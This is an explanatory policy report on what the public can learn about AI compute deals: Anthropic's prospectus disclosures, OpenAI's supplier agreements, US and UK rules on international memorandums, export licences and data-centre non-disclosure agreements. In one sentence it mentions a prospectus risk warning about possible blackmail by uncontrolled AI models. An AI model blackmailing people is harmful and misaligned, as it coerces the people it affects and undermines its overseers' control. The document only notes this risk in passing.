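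The hardest decision is whether to publish the list of trusted partners. Attackers could use it to find organisations with access to a powerful unreleased model, or to pick victims that can't use the model to defend themselves. But secrecy makes favouritism easier. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

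The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners immediately and the partners' names once the model is generally available, when early access would no longer make them special targets. If a version never becomes generally available, as may happen with Mythos, partners with access to it would remain special targets, so their names might have to stay confidential for longer.

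## How do compute contracts between companies become public?

Large compute contracts are hard to keep secret because at least one party is usually a listed company. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose their most important contracts and spending commitments to investors. Private companies have no such duty. Outsiders knew about Anthropic's contracts mainly from press releases, suppliers and leaks until it published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. By 10 November, it had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

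### What listed companies must report

A listed American company must file a Form 8-K, a short public report, within four business days of signing a "material definitive agreement". The agreement has to be binding, so a letter of intent usually doesn't count. It also has to fall outside the company's ordinary business, which exempts many compute contracts because renting servers is routine for both cloud companies and AI developers. The exemption does not apply if the company's business depends substantially on the contract, as a developer's might if one supplier provided most of its computing power.

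A company that signs such a contract must also attach the text to one of its public filings. It can black out terms that are not material and that it normally keeps confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to do this, though SEC staff can ask for the full text afterwards. Companies often remove prices and volumes, which are much of what outsiders want to know about a compute contract.

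Contracts that neither rule covers can still be included in the totals that companies report. Accounting standards require a buyer to disclose significant leases it has signed and large long-term purchases it cannot cancel, including the amounts due for those purchases in each of the next five years. The seller reports its "remaining performance obligations", which are contracted revenue it has not yet earned. The seller must also disclose when one customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but accounting standards do not require it to name the customer.

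All these disclosure duties depend on whether the information would matter to an investor. A $2 billion contract could decide the future of a small data-centre company, while Microsoft might not need to mention it.

### What outsiders learned while Anthropic was private

A private developer can announce a contract and leave out the price. In October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced a deal for more than a gigawatt of capacity and up to a million of Google's TPU chips. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reported that Anthropic described the deal as worth "tens of billions of dollars". Anthropic gave no dollar figure when it announced another agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom in April 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

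The price of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX became public through SpaceX's prospectus, two weeks after Anthropic announced the deal. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic said it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In the prospectus, published on 20 May as SpaceX prepared to list its shares, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment beyond pointing to a post by one of its founders.

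SpaceX was less open after it sold its shares. In its third-quarter report it attributed 34.5 per cent of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic on 29 October, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Many readers could have guessed this, because Anthropic had published the size of the contract three days earlier.

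The biggest suppliers disclose less, because even a very large contract can be hidden within their company-wide totals. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a $12.3 billion gain in Amazon's accounts for one quarter, which Amazon attributed mainly to its preferred stock in Anthropic. The gain showed that Anthropic had become more valuable, but not how much computing power it had bought.

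Borrowing can also reveal compute deals. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI, a research group, later used disclosures to trace nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Those disclosures came out after the announcement, so this method is better for reconstructing a build-out than for giving advance warning of it.

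Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and announced the submission in a short notice that gave neither the number of shares nor the price (Anthropic, 2026). American rules let a company keep the draft confidential while SEC staff review it, provided the company publishes it at least fifteen days before presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published on 26 October and set its price range fifteen days later, on 10 November. The public saw the document almost five months after the SEC received it, though some journalists had read it by September.

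### What the October prospectus revealed

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

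Anthropic had to publish this rough split because accounting rules require it to report the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research. It did not have to break down the remaining two-thirds. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates it between training a new model and other research.

*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion over the same six months. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so the figure probably includes salaries and other research costs.

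The prospectus also gave amounts for the largest contracts, which Tom's Hardware collected:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broadcom** (leases of Google's TPUs) | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| **SpaceX** | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
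| **Google** | At least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| **Amazon** | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| **Microsoft** | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| **Nscale** | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | In a few cases, such as missed delivery targets; it pays only for capacity it has accepted |
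| **Lambda** | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | $34.9bn can fall away if Lambda does not secure a site in time |
| **AMD** | Expected to exceed $20bn | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach, but there is no fixed dollar commitment |
| **Google and other TPU providers** | Estimated at $125–150bn | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Unstated; payment depends on available capacity and other conditions |

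The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay commitments. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. For example, if it needed only $80 billion of Amazon's services over the whole period, it would owe another $30 billion for computing power it never used.

The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the agreements could end in late April and late June 2027 if one company gave notice as early as possible. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December 2026, which would total $21.7 billion for the seven months through June. The true minimum is lower because one agreement could end in April. From December onwards, Anthropic is therefore firmly committed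 to less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion in most headlines.

SpaceX can also end the contract by giving notice, which would suddenly deprive Anthropic of a lot of computing capacity. Outsiders would probably find out quickly, because a listed company must normally file an 8-K within four business days when a material contract of this kind ends early. SpaceX could hardly argue that the contract was immaterial when Anthropic provides a third of its revenue.

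The prospectus revealed that Anthropic's suppliers are themselves lending it much of the money it needs to pay them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, according to Mint. Broadcom's financing comes as notes that can turn into shares, at 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026). Before the filing, outsiders might have suspected that suppliers were financing their own sales, but they could not have said by how much.

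### The missing total

The October prospectus did not give the total of these commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) calls the total "redacted", while National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes a table of contractual obligations that Anthropic had left completely blank. "Blank" is more accurate, because the rule that lets companies black out terms applies to the contracts they attach, and they cannot use it to hide an important figure in the prospectus itself. A company can publish a preliminary prospectus with gaps, but it has to fill the important ones before it sells any shares.

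The table was blank in the first confidential draft and through five confidential amendments. National Law Review found that Anthropic changed the table's categories and greatly expanded its footnotes over that time, which suggests the company was still working out how to classify the contracts. The SEC stopped requiring such a table in 2021, so Anthropic might have avoided some awkward questions by leaving it out.

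Anthropic filled in the table in an amendment on 2 November. On 13 November its June accounts would have become too old to use, so it needed to publish September figures anyway. The amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, of which the company expected to incur $447.5 billion before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Most of the rest runs until 2045. Investors had sixteen days to consider this before Anthropic set the final share price.

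The completed table shows only about $320 billion of the obligations, nearly all of them purchase commitments, according to National Law Review. The other $575 billion is probably mostly leases on equipment and buildings that are not ready yet, since accountants do not record a lease as a debt until the tenant can use the property. To avoid underestimating the total, a reader has to know this rule or find the larger figure elsewhere in the document.

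The 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the first year's bill is slightly more than a year's revenue at that pace. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News, so it could pay that bill even if sales disappointed.

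Such totals leave out computing power that a company buys at short notice. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term capacity, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter. A June list of long-term commitments would not have included that $5 billion.

### Why the published totals differ

Newspapers published several totals for Anthropic's commitments within six weeks. The totals rose by almost $400 billion, mostly because the newspapers counted different things rather than because the company signed new contracts.

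| Total | Date of the information | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| **$518bn** | Confidential draft, reported on 29 September | Six suppliers, including a cancellable SpaceX contract |
| **$269.4bn** | 26 October | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| **$542–567bn** | 26 October | $417bn in commitments, plus $125–150bn of estimated later capacity |
| **$782–807bn** | 26 October | Every contract in the table above |
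| **$895.4bn** | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
| **$900.9bn** | 10 November | The same total, updated |

The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report, available from CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft and AMD add up to $518.2 billion. Reuters also reports that about 80 per cent of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent, so the remaining fifth was the contracts with SpaceX and AMD.

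Between that draft and the October prospectus, the SpaceX ceiling rose by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion. Only these increases, which total $52.9 billion, clearly represent new or enlarged contracts. Tom's Hardware then added $85.9 billion for Nscale and Lambda, which were not in the Reuters total. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a passage showing that the Wall Street Journal had already found those two contracts in a draft with the same Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures. Adding the $125–150 billion of conditional TPU capacity gives $782–807 billion.

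Forlini's range of $542–567 billion includes the same conditional capacity. She writes that Anthropic signed the other $417 billion on 31 December 2025, but Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments on that date at about $55 billion. Hindustan Times counts the $417 billion from the end of 2025 onwards, which fits the Tom's Hardware figure better. If that is right, the range leaves out Anthropic's earlier commitments.

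Anthropic's own total is harder to compare with the others because it excludes $150–175 billion of arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. These probably include the later TPU capacity and the AMD deal. Without those two, the contracts that Tom's Hardware lists total $637 billion, about $258 billion less than Anthropic's figure. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to lease chips and house them in data centres that partners run for it. Forlini puts the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion, but part of that may overlap with the Broadcom leases. Tom's Hardware also notes that the prospectus mentions contracts without describing them.

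The safest figure for what Anthropic firmly owes under the named contracts is $430.6 billion, which covers the Broadcom leases and the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nscale and Lambda could bring it to $516.5 billion if they deliver everything on time. Kahn's claim of "at least $475 billion" in cloud purchases is too strong because it counts the SpaceX and Nscale amounts in full, and those are maximums.

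### OpenAI's announcements of 2025

OpenAI announced even larger deals in 2025, but it has not yet had to publish a prospectus. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders depend mostly on what its suppliers disclose. In October 2025, Observer listed three of the deals: ten gigawatts with Nvidia, six gigawatts with AMD, and $300 billion over five years with Oracle. These deals differed greatly in how binding they were.

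In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems came into use. Two months later it warned in its quarterly report that it might not sign a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia was investing $30 billion in an ordinary funding round instead, and in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the full $100 billion investment would probably not happen. People who took the original announcement as a contract had overestimated OpenAI's funding by as much as $70 billion.

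AMD signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 and filed an 8-K the same day. The filing included an unusual document, a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. The filing disclosed what AMD was giving away and under what conditions, which the deal's headline figure of six gigawatts did not. The companies planned to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, so AMD's annual report for that year should show whether OpenAI has earned the first shares.

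Oracle disclosed its contract with OpenAI before most people knew who the customer was. In a filing of 30 June 2025, it said a cloud contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, which starts in June 2027. In September its remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue not yet recognized, jumped to $455 billion, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years. OpenAI soon confirmed that the deal was worth more than that. Oracle's investors could count this revenue as contracted, but in late 2026 most of it was still years away, and OpenAI had to raise or earn the money to pay for it.

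### What a safety regulator would still not know

An investor wants to know whether Anthropic can pay for its computers. A safety official also needs to know where the computers are, who can enter the building, what is running on them and when the next big training run starts. Securities rules require a company to disclose these facts only if they are important to investors, and even then the company can often describe them in general terms.

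Security is a good reason to keep precise locations out of a prospectus, though some locations are public anyway. Anthropic named Memphis when it announced the Colossus deal, but an official could not learn from its list of suppliers which building holds the weights of its most capable model. Tom's Hardware found no figures in the prospectus for gigawatts or for the share of work each type of chip does.

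The prospectus also contains warnings about cyberattacks and possible blackmail by uncontrolled models, according to the Wall Street Journal passage that Zvi quotes. Companies include such warnings partly so that shareholders cannot later claim the company misled them. Readers can learn from them that a theft could happen, but not whether Anthropic's defences would stop one. Zvi, who read the document closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Safety officials should care that, on his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

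The delivery dates are probably the most useful part for an official because they show roughly when a developer will have enough capacity for a larger training run, often a year or more in advance. But the published terms don't show how the developer will use that capacity. For example, Anthropic expects the last of the SpaceX capacity in December 2026 and plans to start pre-training its next generation of models in January, but it might use all of the new capacity to serve customers.

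Quarterly reports are also too infrequent to track training runs. The 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would together reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about thirteen days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100. A developer could start and finish such a run between two quarterly reports. Investors would see only a somewhat higher computing bill, not the compute figure for each model, which the EU's AI Office can request.

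### The cluster-reporting rule of 2023

The United States briefly required companies to report some of the missing facts to the government. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, their physical and digital security, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

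The order counted a cluster as large if its machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1 would be well above it today. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1, would have had to report the cluster regardless of whether either company was listed or how SpaceX classified the contract.

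These reports were for the government, so the public would have learned little from them directly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly and extending them to activities that companies planned for the following six months. Officials would then have known about many training runs before they started. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing supplies in an emergency and that Biden was using it to routinely regulate an industry.

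The department never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and his own order of June 2026 did not restore the duty to report clusters.

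## What must public bodies disclose about compute agreements?

Governments also make compute agreements. They promise chips to allies, try to attract developers who might build domestically, and negotiate over specific data centre sites. How much they must disclose depends mostly on the document's legal form, and hardly at all on how much computing power it covers. Publication rules apply to treaties, public contracts and planning applications, but usually not to memorandums of understanding, because these are not legally binding. Governments have used such memorandums for some of their largest AI announcements.

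### American law on non-binding agreements

The United States requires disclosure of some memorandums under the Case-Zablocki Act. Congress passed the Act in 1972, after one of its subcommittees discovered military agreements with other countries that it had known nothing about. The Act originally covered only binding agreements, but an amendment that took effect in September 2023 extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

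The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* requires an agency to send the text of an agreement to the State Department within fifteen days of concluding it. Every month, the department sends congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a list of everything signed in the previous month, with the texts and the legal authority for each. The department reports each agreement again when it takes effect. Finally, at least every 120 days, the department must make public the non-binding instruments that became operative during that period.

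A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. The State Department's regulations list factors to consider, including the instrument's importance to relations with another country, any new risk to the whole nation, and interest from Congress or the public. Several of these factors would probably apply to an agreement to supply an ally with advanced AI chips.

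An instrument also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either committee writes to the Secretary of State about it, so the minority party can obtain a text without the majority's help if it knows the arrangement exists. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to ask for the arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included it in its report the following month.

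Some compute agreements would fall outside the Act. It excludes non-binding instruments that rely on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, so a memorandum giving an ally's military access to American computing power might never appear on the monthly list. The other party must also be foreign, so the Act could cover a non-binding memorandum between the Commerce Department and a chip company in Abu Dhabi, but not one with Anthropic or Nvidia.

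The exemptions from publication are broader still. The department does not have to publish an instrument that contains classified information or "any information that is otherwise exempt from public disclosure". Read literally, this exempts a whole document if any passage in it is protected, whereas California's SB 53 lets a developer remove only the protected passage. An agreement might therefore stay unpublished because it includes a company's confidential order for chips. Technical annexes to a published agreement are also exempt, and the number of chips and the location of the buildings would naturally go there.

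### How well the State Department complies

*International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, examined the 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. In one case, Congress learned of an agreement about five months after it was concluded.

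GAO estimated from a sample that the department had published all the non-binding instruments it was required to publish, 78 per cent of them on time. It estimated that the department had published 77 per cent of binding agreements, and 38 per cent on time. Anyone looking for a particular text has to check several web pages and cannot search across them by country or subject.

The more serious problem for compute agreements is that nobody knows whether the list is complete. Agencies need the State Department's approval to conclude binding agreements but not non-binding ones, and they decide for themselves whether a memorandum is significant enough to report. Each month the department asks agencies to reply only if they have something to report, so it cannot tell whether an agency that doesn't reply has nothing to report or forgot. GAO's perfect score for published instruments counts only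 those that agencies had submitted.

The audit period also ended before the large AI agreements of 2025, and there are signs that compliance has since worsened. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, sued the department in March 2026, alleging that it had posted no binding agreement that had taken effect since June 2025. According to *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (Wilczynski, 2026), the missing texts allegedly included Middle East defence agreements.

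On 31 August the court allowed most of the case to proceed. It reasoned that the Act is a public-disclosure law, so not getting a text that the department must publish is itself an injury. If that reasoning survives, people who want a missing text could sue, which they can't do under SB 53. Other judges may disagree, because the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts also require plaintiffs to show how lacking the information harmed them.

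### Britain's treaty procedure

Britain has no equivalent rule for memorandums. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. The Act defines a treaty as an agreement that is binding under international law, so ministers can avoid this procedure by using a non-binding memorandum instead. In 2022, a House of Lords committee criticised the government for doing this with its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda.

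The law on treaties does not require ministers to publish memorandums, however much computing power they provide for. Ministers often publish them anyway, and MPs can ask about them.

### Three agreements from 2025

The US and UK governments published their Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, the day they signed it, according to techUK's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* contains the text, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On compute, the two countries "intend" to work together on building AI infrastructure, to give researchers access to computing power through their national research programmes, and to promote exports of chips, data centres and models. The memorandum doesn't specify any number of chips or name any sites, and it doesn't commit either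 country to spending money.

The memorandum's text, public since September, shows that it becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement between Britain and the United States. That clause made it possible for the United States to suspend the deal three months later. British officials said that the Americans had pushed for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

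The same clause shows a weakness in the American law. If the memorandum qualified, the State Department had to send it to Congress by the end of October 2025, because signing triggers that duty. But the department has to publish an instrument only once it becomes operative. If the White House had not released the text voluntarily, the department could have withheld it from the public for as long as the trade talks were stuck.

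Less is public about the agreement with the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued matching announcements of a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The UAE's was titled *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). They described a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, which would meet "robust US security standards". They referred to a set of joint commitments but did not include the text of an agreement.

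Those security standards matter most to people worried about where the chips end up. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, published by the UAE Embassy, describes a system that G42, an Emirati technology company, is piloting to track the chips cryptographically and let American partners see in real time who is using them. It also describes a binding agreement between G42 and Microsoft on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, made in consultation with both governments. The embassy has an interest in making these controls sound strong. Americans with access to the tracking system may be able to check how well they work, but the public can't, and the Case-Zablocki Act does not cover a contract between two companies.

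The Saudi agreement was even harder to read. On 18 November 2025, during a visit by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing an AI memorandum that would give Saudi Arabia access to American technology and protect that technology from adversaries. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) reports that the White House, when asked for more, said no further details were available. The next day the State Department described a "strategic partnership" on AI that included the supply of advanced semiconductors, according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The memorandum and the partnership may be the same document.

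If the Saudi memorandum qualified under the Act and took effect on signature, the State Department should have sent the text to Congress by the end of December 2025 and published it by 18 March 2026. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. It posts non-binding instruments in compressed files sorted by month, so a text can be public for some time before anyone outside the government notices it.

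Leaders can also make agreements orally. The Act requires officials to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement, but the Congressional Research Service finds no clear requirement to do so for a non-binding one. If a president made a non-binding oral agreement with another leader on a supply of chips, the State Department might have nothing to report.

### Who hears about chip exports?

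Even with these memorandums in place, an American company needs an export licence to sell advanced AI chips to the Gulf, and officials settle the quantity and the buyer when they approve it. Around the time of the Saudi visit, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 70,000 advanced chips to two companies, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. The companies were G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

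The public knows this because the department chose to announce it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can ask to see them, but members may not disclose confidential details unless the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest.

In August 2025, Congress began requiring the Commerce Department to report every year to two congressional committees on licence applications for buyers who are on certain US restriction lists and in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The report lists the applicant, the item, the buyer and the decision, but everything except aggregate statistics is confidential. It doesn't cover the Gulf approvals, because neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is under such an embargo.

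These rules are much weaker than the ones for weapons. Before a large arms sale, the president must formally notify Congress, which usually has up to 30 days to pass a resolution blocking it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply a similar system to advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, weeks after President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Under the committee's version, officials would have to notify Congress and wait 30 days before licensing exports to China and a few other adversaries.

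The president could veto a resolution that blocked a sale, so the bill would mainly give Congress a month's notice. The case against it is that a month is a long time in the chip business, and that rivals could profit if details of a pending order leaked. Arms makers have faced similar delays for decades, although they have fewer competitors who could deliver quickly. The bill would change little for the Gulf, where a sale of tens of thousands of chips would still require no advance notice to Congress.

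### Agreements between a government and a developer

The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and has published both. They are voluntary and describe areas where the two sides hope to work together, including public services. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further instead of buying them off the shelf.

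Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must publish notices about most large contracts. They must generally also publish the text of any contract worth more than £5 million, with sensitive commercial information removed. The Act applies to contracts made for payment or something else of value, so a free pilot may require no notice, even if it gives a developer a head start in winning the paid contract that follows.

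In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for job seekers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* said that using the assistant would be optional and that a pilot would begin later in the year. The release did not give a price, name the model or state who would supply the computing power, though it did give the amount of a separate $1 million gift from Meta.

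Ordinary cloud contracts are more visible. *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the tax authority awarded Amazon a ten-year, £473 million contract and the Ministry of Defence made a £400 million deal with Google. But publishing contracts one at a time has not produced a reliable overview. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft provide up to 80 per cent of the government's cloud services but that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence".

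The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that data on digital spending in general was too poor for the government to make informed decisions or hold anyone to account. One witness told MPs that officials occasionally tried to map the spending in full, found that it took a very long time, and did not want to repeat it every year. So some of what outsiders cannot find out about public compute is also unknown to the government. A disclosure rule would not reveal those figures unless someone first had to collect them.

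### The dispute over Britain's investment totals

British ministers have been much keener to publish large figures for private investment. They promoted the US–UK deal by citing £31 billion that American technology companies had promised to invest, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Special Relationship Reboot?*. A 2026 Guardian investigation of this and other announcements suggested that "the money isn't real", that the data centres might not be new, and that nobody could account for the promised jobs.

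Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the totals describe a pipeline of projects at different stages. In City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*, he said nobody was claiming that Britain already had "sixty-eight billion or whatever" of working data centres. He pointed to live data centres in Lancashire and construction in the north-east of England.

Much of the argument is about which stage a project has to reach before anyone should count it.

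| Stage | What has happened | What the public can usually see in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | A company has announced that it intends to invest | A press release; the company has no general duty to list the projects or report progress |
| **Contract** | A buyer or supplier has a legal obligation | Notices and some texts if a public body is the buyer; otherwise mainly company filings |
| **Planning consent** | The owner may build, but does not have to | The application and the decision, sometimes under the name of a property company |
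| **Working data centre** | Customers are using the computers | The building; the owner does not generally have to publish the number of chips or who uses them |

These stages don't always come in this order. A developer can get planning consent before it has a customer, or sign a customer before it has a site. A project can also stop at any point. Planning permission in England normally lapses if work doesn't begin within three years. In September 2026 the Scottish government paused all new developments of very large data centres and put 24 projects on hold, The Straits Times reports.

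Narayan answers the complaint that the buildings don't exist yet reasonably well. Large data centres take years to build, and a government would be foolish to announce them only when they opened. But Narayan does not address the suggestion that some of the data centres may not be new. If a company planned a project before ministers announced it, the project can be real and still be poor evidence that the government attracted any investment. The same project could also appear in two announcements, once under the company that owns the building and again under the one that will fill it with chips.

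Outsiders can't settle this from a total of £68 billion. They would need a list of projects showing the stage each had reached and when the company first decided on it. Ministers may not have such a list, since companies make the pledges and can change their minds without telling anyone. Onwurah's committee blamed hype for a similar problem with another figure, the £45 billion a year that digital technology could supposedly save the government. It warned that such optimistic projections encourage officials to believe that over-optimism will be rewarded.

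### Non-disclosure agreements for data centres

A planning register helps residents only after a developer has applied. In the United States, a data-centre developer may approach a county many months earlier, using a code name for the project and a company formed to buy the land. Before describing the project, the developer asks officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can cover the identity of the eventual owner or user and the site's electricity and water needs. Officials may then negotiate tax breaks, a land sale and utility connections without being able to tell residents who they are dealing with. Residents often first hear of the project when the land needs rezoning, because that usually requires a public hearing.

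Such agreements are common. In 2025, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague at the University of Mary Washington found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed them. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states that year and found that local officials had signed agreements in most cases. Neither count shows how long the secrecy lasted or what it covered. Duration matters because an agreement that expires before the first hearing does much less harm than one that continues through the final vote.

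In June 2025, supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, voted three to two to approve a land sale and rezoning for a data centre called "Project Blue", while the identity of the company that would use it was still secret. The following month, a local news site found Amazon's cloud business named in a 2023 county document. In August, after crowded public meetings about water and electricity, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a plan to annex the site, which would have given the project access to city water. The council might have rejected the plan anyway, but its members knew much more when they voted than the county supervisors had.

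The secrecy can also leave elected officials uninformed. Officials in Memphis signed such agreements before June 2024, when xAI announced Colossus 1, the data centre whose capacity Anthropic now rents. City council members complained that they had learned of the project no earlier than the public did.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners who know that Google or Meta is buying will ask for more money. A rival that learns where a company is expanding, and how much power it has reserved, can estimate its future computing capacity or try to secure the same power first. Companies also compare several sites at once and don't want to raise hopes in towns they will reject. Local officials often sign confidentiality agreements because they expect the developer to go to the next county if they refuse.

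The land-price argument is good until the developer has bought the land or secured the right to buy it at a fixed price. After that, it gives no reason to hide the buyer's identity from the people voting on the project. The capacity argument applies for longer, because a site's electricity use is a fairly good guide to how many chips it can run.

Secrecy about water use is harder to defend. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining the water use figures for Google's data centres there, arguing that they were a trade secret. The city gave up after thirteen months. The figures showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Google now publishes the annual water use of individual sites, so it apparently doesn't think competitors can gain much from the information.

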